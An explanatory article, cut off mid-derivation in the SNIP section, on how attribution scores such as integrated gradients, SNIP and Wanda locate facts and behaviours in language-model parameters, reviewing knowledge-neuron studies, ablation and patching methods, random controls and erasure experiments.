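# How well integrated gradients, SNIP and Wanda scores locate knowledge and behaviour in a model's parameters

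## What does a parameter attribution score claim to measure?

A parameter attribution score estimates how much one part of a neural network, such as a weight, a neuron or a larger component, matters to something the network does. This may be recalling one fact, a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, or using language in general. Researchers rank the parts by score. They delete the lowest-scoring weights to shrink a model (pruning). They change the highest-scoring ones to rewrite a fact (editing) or remove chosen information (unlearning), or study them to explain how the model works. Integrated gradients, SNIP and Wanda are three well-known attribution scores. All three rank parameters by "importance", a word that covers several claims, any of which can be true without the others.

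### The model and its parts

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next or, in some older models, to every token that could fill a blank. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right token a low probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability.

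The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. If the entry for weight $w$ is $g$, a small change $\Delta w$ changes the loss by about $g\,\Delta w$. Training uses these entries to determine which way to move each weight, and many attribution scores reuse them after training. The approximation holds for small changes, and deleting a weight may not be a small change.

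Inside the transformer, each token has a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer computes its output from the current sum and adds that output to it. Attention layers consist of several heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token separately. Because all layers add to the same sum, a later layer can use, amplify or cancel what an earlier layer added.

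The output of an MLP layer is itself a sum, with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i,\qquad m_i(x)=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector, $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $v_i$ is its value vector, the weights through which it adds to the stream. Newer models compute the activation with a more elaborate formula, but the neuron still contributes its activation times its value vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this sum as a memory, in which $k_i$ is a key that matches a pattern in the input and $v_i$ is the content that the match retrieves. The formula describes what the layer computes, leaving out only constant bias terms, but the idea that a value vector holds a fact is a hypothesis about what training puts there.

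### From a score to an intervention

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". They followed steps that most later studies share. They chose a target output, the probability of the right answer ("Dublin"), and a calibration set, the examples on which to compute the scores. Their calibration set consisted of differently worded prompts for the same fact. They scored every MLP neuron on every prompt, kept those above a fifth of the prompt's highest score, and then kept only those that recurred across most of the prompts. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons. The Irish fact had two, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Finally, they intervened by setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, which reduced the probability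 of the right answer by 29% on average over the relations they tested.

Other studies select a fixed share instead of using a threshold, such as the top 10% of neurons for unlearning or the bottom half of the weights for pruning. In this literature, localisation means claiming that the selected units are responsible for the fact or behaviour.

Attribution scores are used because testing each parameter directly takes too much computation. The version of BERT in this experiment has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, so removing the neurons one at a time would take 36,864 runs of the model for each prompt. Testing single weights this way is impractical in a model with billions of them. A single backward pass gives a gradient for every weight. The score is therefore a substitute for a direct measurement, and it depends on the choices made in computing it. For example, a neuron's high score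 for "Dublin" holds for that target and the prompts used.

### Five things "important" can mean

The easiest claim to test is one of *effect*, that removing the neuron changes the output. This can be true of a neuron that has nothing specifically to do with Dublin. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a model's activations on a factual prompt carry many kinds of information at once, including the language of the sentence, the entity it is about, and the fact that a location should come next. Damage to any of these can make the model answer wrongly, so a neuron that detects English text could pass the test.

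A stronger claim is about *storage*, that the neuron's own weights hold the link between Ireland and Dublin. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though its own parameters do not encode the ability. For example, if an early neuron adds the Dublin signal to the stream and a late neuron boosts it, removing the late neuron loses the answer, but the association is stored in the early one. To test for storage more directly, Sun and colleagues take a base model and a copy trained further in some ability, transplant one component's weights from the copy into the base model, and measure how much of the ability's internal signature appears. Storage can also exist without effect. If two neurons each hold the association, removing either one leaves the other to supply "Dublin".

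*Specificity* means that the neuron matters for this fact and for little else. A large effect on the fact does not establish this. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a whole model collapse, so removing them disrupts recall of Ireland's capital, but also recall of France's capital and arithmetic. Components with less extreme effects can also lack specificity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a gradient-based score to select the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered for each of six tasks, in five models. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the set for another task. Even a specific neuron may not store the fact, since it could respond only to questions about Ireland's capital and merely pass along what an earlier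 layer had retrieved.

Another claim is that the neuron is the *best place to edit*. But an edit can make the model answer "Cork" without changing the weights that hold "Dublin", because the residual stream is a sum and a strong enough "Cork" signal from a later layer can outweigh the old one. The storage site may also be hard to edit if hundreds of value vectors each hold a small part of the association. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at a located component doesn't show whether success rises with the strength of the localisation, whether the behaviour change required that component, or whether another component would have worked better.

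*Uniqueness*, the claim that no other place would work, is the hardest to support. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully by optimising an edit at each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads, one at a time. Five of these edits each worked as well as their benchmark of training across the whole model, and the usual locating method would not have picked any of those five heads. Testing only one of the five would have seemed to provide excellent evidence that truthfulness was located there and nowhere else.

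Published work often fails to keep such claims separate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the method had established. In a typical case, researchers show an effect experimentally and then write that the component "encodes" something. The count depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so it measures loose wording more than false findings.

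### Ablation and patching

Experimenters measure a neuron's effect by replacing its activation $m_i(x)$. Zero ablation replaces it with 0. For an MLP neuron, this is equivalent to setting the value vector $v_i$ to zero, because either change deletes the term $m_iv_i$ from the sum. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. If a neuron's activation stays near 2 on all text, zero ablation removes a roughly constant $2v_i$ that later layers may depend on, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation can therefore overstate how much a neuron contributes to a particular fact.

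Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Ireland is", overwrite one neuron's activation with the saved one, and check whether probability has moved from "Dublin" to "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a capital, so the swap isolates whatever depends on the country.

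The direction of the patch changes what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "noising" from "denoising". Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run, to test whether the component is necessary to keep the right answer. Denoising puts a normal activation into the altered run, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Causal tracing, a common way to locate facts, is a form of denoising in which the altered run is made by adding random noise to the embedding of the subject ("Ireland").

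Restoring a neuron and disrupting it can lead to different conclusions about its importance. If either of two neurons can supply the answer "Dublin", restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one changes nothing. If the answer needs both, disrupting one removes it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows for a simplified single-block model that the effects of patching and ablating a component depend on different quantities, and that neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions. Real models do contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, so ablation still showed an effect but greatly understated it.

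An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. The effects measured with the corrected code were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

### Why a test needs a random control

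Removing any 5% of a network does some harm, so removing the top-scoring 5% is evidence for the score only to the extent that it does more harm than removing the same number of units at random. The same caution applies to methods that remove nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard techniques produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

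A uniform random draw is often too weak a control, because scores tend to concentrate their choices in certain layers, and layers differ greatly in how much damage they can absorb. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the harm from deleting six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early ones. A score that only favoured those layers would beat a uniform control without any information about individual neurons. A layer-matched random control prevents this by drawing, from each layer, as many unselected units as the score selected there. For single weights, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control that matches the random set by weight matrix and by size, with ten size bands within each matrix, so that a score cannot beat it simply by picking large weights.

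Huang's corrected experiment applied such controls to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, as it completed a repeated four-word sequence. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. The selected heads' effect is therefore well established for this task, but the evidence that it is specific to copying is weak. Ablating them affected copying more than an unrelated arithmetic task, but the difference was only marginally larger than chance would give (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

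The number of random draws also matters. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that a few random sets of neurons include "load-bearing" ones and do outsized damage, so a handful of draws can give a misleading baseline. The smallest possible p-value is 1/321 with 320 draws and 1/6 with five. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five draws and found that its selected edit fell within the random range in some settings. For those settings it treats attribution only as a source of candidates, which seems the right default for any score without a control.

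### Measuring agreement between a ranking and an effect

When experimenters have measured the effect of every unit, they can compare the whole ranking with it. Spearman's rank correlation replaces scores and effects by their ranks. With $n$ units, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of unit $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Huang's head effects had a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data, so the measurement was stable. Scores can be much less stable. Li and Subramani found an average correlation of only 0.36 between two attribution methods applied to the same examples. Since every unit counts equally, a high correlation can come from the thousands of unimportant units in the middle of the list and hide disagreement about the few at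 the top.

Recall and the area under the ROC curve need a known set of right answers. Experimenters can create one by planting information, which means training a new fact into chosen parameters while freezing the rest. Recall is the share of the planted units that appear in the selection. A random selection of 10% of all units has an expected recall of 10%, which is the baseline for a selection of that size. The area under the ROC curve needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted unit scores higher than a randomly chosen other unit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

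The same ranking can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that 100 of BERT's 36,864 neurons hold a planted fact, and that a score ranks 368 other neurons first and those 100 directly after them. The area under the curve is 0.99, but recall is 1% in the top 1% of neurons and 100% in the top 2%. Someone who edits only the top 100 neurons would change none of the neurons that hold the fact.

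## How do integrated gradients pick out "knowledge neurons", and do those neurons hold facts?

Dai and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to find knowledge neurons. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed the original method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to divide a network's output among its inputs, for example to find the pixels that led an image classifier to its label. Applying the method to neurons inside the network instead of inputs changes what the score means.

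### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can miss an input that matters. The function $F(h)=\min(1,h)$ rises with $h$ until it reaches 1, then stays flat. At $h=2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient score for $h$ is also 0, even though setting $h$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an equivalent function. Language models have flat regions too. For example, the probability of an answer hardly changes once it is close to 1.

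Their remedy is to add up the gradient over the whole way from "absent" to "present". One first chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding. The input then moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value $x$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way covered. The score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

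In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $h=2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its integral over $\alpha$ is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance covered, 2, gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output.

This holds in general. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ gives the total change:

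$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It makes every score relative to the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the input $h=2$ would score 0, because the output is the same at 1 and 2.

In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

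With 20 points in the example, nine fall on the rising part and one falls exactly on the corner, where software usually sets the slope to 0. The score is then 0.9, and with 200 points it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most networks, and they advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the actual change in the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended integrated gradients with axioms because they did not trust experiments to judge it. Blanking out the highest-scoring pixels may lower a classifier's confidence only because the network has never seen such an image. So they required, among other things, that an input get some credit whenever changing it alone changes the output, and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores however they are built. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of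 its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. All these axioms concern how to divide credit among inputs, so they offer little help in locating a stored fact, because where a network stores something depends on how it is built.

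### From inputs to neurons

Dai and colleagues treated a neuron's activation as the input. Let $P(m_i)$ be the probability of the right answer when an experimenter sets the activation of neuron $i$ to $m_i$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual, and let $\bar m_i$ be the neuron's normal activation. With a baseline of 0, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar m_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\,d\alpha$$

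They approximated the integral with 20 steps and scored only the activations at the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

As written, this formula changes one neuron at a time. Completeness with a single input then gives $\mathrm{Attr}_i=P(\bar m_i)-P(0)$, which is the effect of zero-ablating the neuron. Apart from the error of the sum, one run with the neuron switched off would give the same number.

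Code can instead scale all the neurons of a layer together, which takes much less compute because each backward pass then gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer. The scores then add up to the effect of ablating the entire layer, but a neuron's score need not match the effect of ablating that neuron alone. In an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose, the output is $\min(h_1,h_2)$, with $h_1=1$ and $h_2=3$. As both grow from 0 in proportion, $h_1$ is always the smaller, so it alone determines the output and receives the full score of 1, while $h_2$ receives 0. But ablating either of them takes the output from 1 to 0, so a ranking by score would wrongly put $h_2$ at the bottom. The opposite error can occur when either of two neurons would suffice, because one can then receive a positive score even though ablating it alone changes nothing.

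The running time Dai and colleagues report suggests that they scaled whole layers. Finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took them 13.3 seconds on average. Scaling BERT's 36,864 neurons one at a time, in 20 steps, would need over 6.6 million gradient computations, or about half a million per second. Scaling layer by layer would need only 2,160, or about 160 per second, a far more realistic rate for the graphics processors they used. This is only an inference from arithmetic, but if it is right, the published results rest on scores that differ from the ablation effects in the formula.

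After applying a threshold to the scores, Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred across a fact's prompts. This step is meant to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording, and it assumes that the neurons for the fact itself are the same in every wording. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered this figure five percentage points at a time until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. Their final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore not evidence that facts occupy few neurons, because the same procedure would have returned a similar number if each fact were spread over thousands.

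### Activations and weights

A score for an activation does not directly give a score for any weight. At a single position, scaling the activation has the same effect as scaling the value vector. But the model uses the same weights at every position in the text, and Dai and colleagues scored the activation only at the blank. Zeroing the value vector also removes the neuron's output at the word "Ireland", where that output may have a different effect.

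The score's calculation also leaves out whatever made the activation high, so a neuron that only amplifies an earlier signal can score as high as one that stores the fact.

Integrated gradients can also score weights directly. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IGU-LoRA*, do this during fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a compact addition $\Delta W$ to each. They scale the whole addition from zero to its current value and score each of its weights $w_{ij}$ by

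$$s(w_{ij})=\left|\,w_{ij}\int_0^1\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\alpha\,\Delta W)}{\partial w_{ij}}\,d\alpha\,\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Because all the weights in the matrix move together, the scores (before taking absolute values) add up to the effect of the whole addition, and no single score is the effect of deleting that weight. Zero makes sense as a baseline here, since $\Delta W=0$ simply restores the original matrix. Scaling an original weight matrix down to zero would instead take the path through badly damaged models. Cui and colleagues use the scores to decide how large an addition each matrix should get, and make no claim about where facts are.

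### The original evidence

Dai and colleagues tested their knowledge neurons on 27,738 facts in 34 relations from ParaRel, a collection of differently worded templates for factual relations. For comparison, they also tested the most active neurons. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, while zeroing the most active neurons lowered it by only 1.5%. Doubling the activations of the knowledge neurons raised the probability by 31.2%, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it by 1.3%. An open-source reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, obtained broadly similar results on another version of BERT, though zeroing the neurons affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original.

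So the effect seems real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the scores are at least close to ablation effects, zeroing the top scorers largely repeats the measurement that selected them. The comparison was also weak, because the most active neurons had an average activation of 2.47 on text about the fact and 2.24 on random text, so they probably responded to something general. Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, but the suppression test had no control that suppressed random neurons from the same layers.

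Some of the neurons seem to go with the relation ("capital of") and not with a single fact. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, out of about four each, while two from different relations shared 0.09. Dai and colleagues also collected web texts about each fact. The average activation was 0.485 on texts containing both the subject and the answer, and close to zero on texts with only the subject (0.019) or on random text (−0.018). However, they blanked out the answer in the texts that contained it and random words in the texts with only the subject, so the neurons may have reacted to what kind of word was missing. The two Irish neurons were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and much less active on one that calls it an iconic destination. Neurons that detect a request for a capital would fit this pattern just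 as well as neurons that hold the name of Ireland's capital.

The editing experiment came closer to a claim about weights. With $t$ and $t'$ as the word embeddings of the old and new answers, Dai and colleagues changed the value vector of each selected neuron to

$$v_i-t+8\,t'$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tests this edit on ten facts per relation. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer lost first place in 48.5%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons never produced the new answer and displaced the old one in 4.7% of cases. But the edit adds a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to a value vector, so it should work through any neuron that is active on the prompt, and random neurons often aren't. Neurons with similar activations would have been a better control. Without that control, the result shows only that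 editing knowledge neurons can change the output.

For each of four relations, they also tried to erase all the relation's facts at once by zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across those facts. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 28 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 28 for the right answer.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
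|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450 | 2996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279 | 5202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The effect was clearly selective, since other relations were damaged much less, but it hardly erased the facts. The probability BERT gave the correct citizenship fell from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38, and BERT had given the correct birthplaces and occupations very little probability to begin with. Dai and colleagues called their editing and erasing studies preliminary.

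### The same method finds grammar

Later work often refers to the "knowledge neuron thesis", the idea that a model recalls facts from its MLP weights as if from a key-value memory. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested it by running the same search on grammar rather than facts. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "those horses" and "that horses". From a thousand such pairs they took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", placed each in a thousand sentences, and searched for its "knowledge neurons" in BERT.

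Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from 0) appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words generally, including "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. It also raised the probability of most singular words. Zeroing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect.

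By the thesis's own measures, grammatical number was about as well localised as facts are. Its neurons lay in the same top layers as those for facts, and about as many passed the thresholds. But zeroing the neurons for grammatical number changed few decisions. BERT preferred the grammatical word in all the sentences of the main test before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. Three related tests showed drops of 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

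The 29% that Dai and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because it was a relative change in probability. If "Dublin" loses 29% of its probability, falling from 0.60 to about 0.43, it may still be far ahead of every other word. A drop of that size can be enough to help explain where the probability comes from, but not to stop the model from answering "Dublin".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than factual or linguistic knowledge. They point out that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" usually precedes a plural noun, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together more than a grammatical rule.

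Defenders of knowledge neurons could reply that a memory can hold grammar as well as facts, so finding grammar by the same method doesn't rule out finding facts. They could add that the plural neuron affects words outside the search, as one would hope of a meaningful unit. Few decisions may have changed only because the thresholds keep the number of neurons between two and five, and Dai and colleagues had already noted that a relation with more widely spread neurons would need a larger intervention. But the search will apparently return a few neurons for any regular link between a context and a word, so finding a few neurons this way doesn't show that they store a fact.

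### One fact, different neurons

The filter across prompts assumes that differently worded questions about a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption by finding the neurons for each wording separately. They then computed a consistency score for the fact:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

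The experiments used ParaRel facts, three models (GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b) and three methods of finding neurons. With a fixed cut-off for the score, 42% of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. With a cut-off that an algorithm chose from the data, the shares were 53%, 70% and 70%.

These percentages depend on the cut-off, so the scores themselves are more informative, and they were low throughout. With Dai and colleagues' method and the fixed cut-off, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b averaged 0.03 and the "consistent" ones only 0.16, so about five in six of the consistent facts' neurons turned up for only one wording. Chen and colleagues' significance test adds nothing, because it compares two groups that they formed by splitting the facts on this same score.

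To guard against the low overlap being noise, Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as shared even if it appeared for only two wordings. But the three ways of finding neurons are all versions of integrated gradients, so a weakness in the score itself would affect them all. It therefore matters that the researchers also intervened, erasing facts by zeroing the weights of the selected neurons. They measured success at erasing the fact in the original wording, erasing it in other wordings, and leaving unrelated facts intact (1 is best for each). The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8b.

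| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

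For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings affected the others too, but also did great damage elsewhere. Some of that damage may come simply from erasing more neurons, as the comparison does not include a random set of the same size.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing "knowledge localisation" with "query localisation". In their account, neurons are tied to a question more than to a fact, and the attention layers select which neurons to use. To test the role of attention, they suppressed the strongest attention scores. The activations of the question's knowledge neurons fell sharply, those of other neurons changed little, and the right answer became less likely. This fits the idea of selection, but it would also happen if attention merely carried the information about Ireland to the place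 where the model produces the answer, since neurons that depend on that information would activate less without it.

The last row of the table doesn't quite fit the theory. Chen and colleagues gave each neuron its average score over all wordings minus a penalty for variation, and erased the neurons that scored highest. This raised success on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30 with little damage elsewhere. Even the inconsistent facts therefore have some neurons that recur across wordings, and Dai and colleagues were right to look for them. But success on the original wording was still only 0.34, so these neurons are far from all there is to the fact.

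A fact may also be stored in a fixed place that these scores miss. Suppose an early layer supplies the link between Ireland and Dublin, and different late neurons pass it on depending on how the question is worded. Scores computed where the model produces the answer tend to favour late layers, so they would pick out different neurons as the wording changed, even if the fact were always stored in the same place. The low consistency is therefore strong evidence against the selected neurons being where the fact is stored, but much weaker evidence against the fact having a fixed location.

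### Other scores, other units

Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, do without gradients, mainly because integrated gradients takes too long on models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Let $x$ be the residual stream just before neuron $i$ adds its contribution $m_iv_i$. The neuron's score for the answer $w$ is the increase in log-probability

$$\log p(w\mid x+m_iv_i)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

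where they compute $p$ by applying the model's final output step to the stream at that point, as if no further layers followed. One ordinary run of the model supplies everything needed for the scores.

They compared their score with seven other quick scores, such as the size of the activation, on 1,350 sentences in GPT2-large and 3,141 in Llama-7B. When they zeroed the parameters of the ten top-ranked neurons under each score, the rank and probability of the right answer fell most with their score. The seven didn't include integrated gradients, so the result doesn't show that their score is better than integrated gradients. Like the suppression test of Dai and colleagues, this test measures only the neurons' effect on the answer.

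The score finds what Yu and Ananiadou call value neurons, which push towards the answer directly. These were all in deep layers, partly because the score gives a neuron no credit for its effects through later layers. To find the neurons that activate the value neurons, they took the inner product of each earlier contribution to the stream with the value neuron's input weights. Many of these "query neurons" were in shallow and middle layers, and they need not contain anything about the answer. Intervening on either 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons changed predictions substantially, so a large effect doesn't show which group holds the fact.

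A more radical response is to stop using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues, the group behind query localisation, argued that a neuron usually responds to several unrelated facts, so no choice of neurons can isolate a single fact. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. To ablate a feature, they rewrote an activation in this form, set the feature to zero, converted the result back, and replaced the original activation with it.

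In two Gemma-2 models, ablating the selected features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as ablating knowledge neurons. The comparison favours these features, because the residual stream also contains everything earlier layers have added. Features of the MLP's own activations are a fairer comparison with neurons, and ablating them lowered the probability almost as much. Features were also easier to interpret. A language model predicted how active each unit would be, and its predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual activations for features, roughly four times the correlation for neurons.

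The researchers then trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and tried to erase them. To erase a feature, they found the MLP neurons it draws on most and zeroed the corresponding weights in the layer's output matrix. This succeeded on about 70% of reworded questions and preserved about 70% of unrelated facts. Zeroing the value vectors of knowledge neurons succeeded on about 25% of reworded questions and preserved about 20% of unrelated facts.

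This is good evidence that knowledge neurons are a poor unit for erasure, and it suggests that their problems come partly from using neurons as the unit rather than from the idea of localisation. But a feature is part of the autoencoder, not the model. *The Knowledge Microscope* calls its own method of translating features back into weights suboptimal, and without a good translation, a feature can show what the model represents but not which parameters hold it.

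## How do SNIP and Wanda score individual weights?

SNIP and Wanda score weights directly, so their results don't have to be translated from activations or features back into parameters. Both avoid the need to delete weights one at a time and measure the effect. SNIP estimates how much deleting a weight would change the loss, while Wanda computes how much it would change the output of that weight's layer.

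### The loss change from deleting a weight

Let $L$ be the loss on the calibration set and $g_q$ the gradient entry for weight $w_q$. Deleting the weight changes it by $-w_q$. A Taylor expansion writes the resulting change in loss as a series:

$$\Delta L_q=-g_qw_q+\tfrac12H_{qq}w_q^2+\dots$$

The first term assumes that the current slope continues unchanged until the weight reaches zero. The second corrects for curvature, where $H_{qq}$ is the rate at which the slope itself changes. For a set $S$ of deleted weights, the expansion is

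$$\Delta L_S=-\sum_{q\in S}g_qw_q+\tfrac12\sum_{q\in S}\sum_{r\in S}H_{qr}w_qw_r+\dots$$

The Hessian is the matrix of all the second derivatives $H_{qr}$. Because of its off-diagonal entries, deleting two weights together can do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone.

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in loss from deleting it. To avoid measuring this for each weight, the paper approximated it with a Taylor expansion of the loss. It assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the first-order term vanishes. It also dropped the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian $H$ and all terms beyond second order, which leaves $\tfrac12H_{qq}w_q^2$ for weight $w_q$. In a digit-recognition network with about 2,600 parameters, the sum of these saliencies predicted the actual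 loss well for the first 800 or so deletions. After that, the neglected terms became too large.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that the Hessian had large off-diagonal entries in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those entries and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. The saliency of weight $w_q$ becomes $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have a curvature of 1, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, so that either can largely replace the other. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5, and Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each about 0.1. The lower figure is the increase in loss after the other weight has been adjusted, so it would badly understate the effect of ablating a weight without that adjustment.

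### SNIP

SNIP uses the first-order term, which Optimal Brain Damage drops. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, designed it to prune networks before training, when the weights are still random and the loss is nowhere near a minimum. They multiply each weight $w_j$ by a mask $c_j$, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is deleted. Instead of setting each mask to 0 in turn, they let the masks vary continuously and ask how fast the loss changes as a mask starts to move away from 1. By the chain rule,

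$$\left.\frac{\partial L(c\odot w)}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1}=w_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

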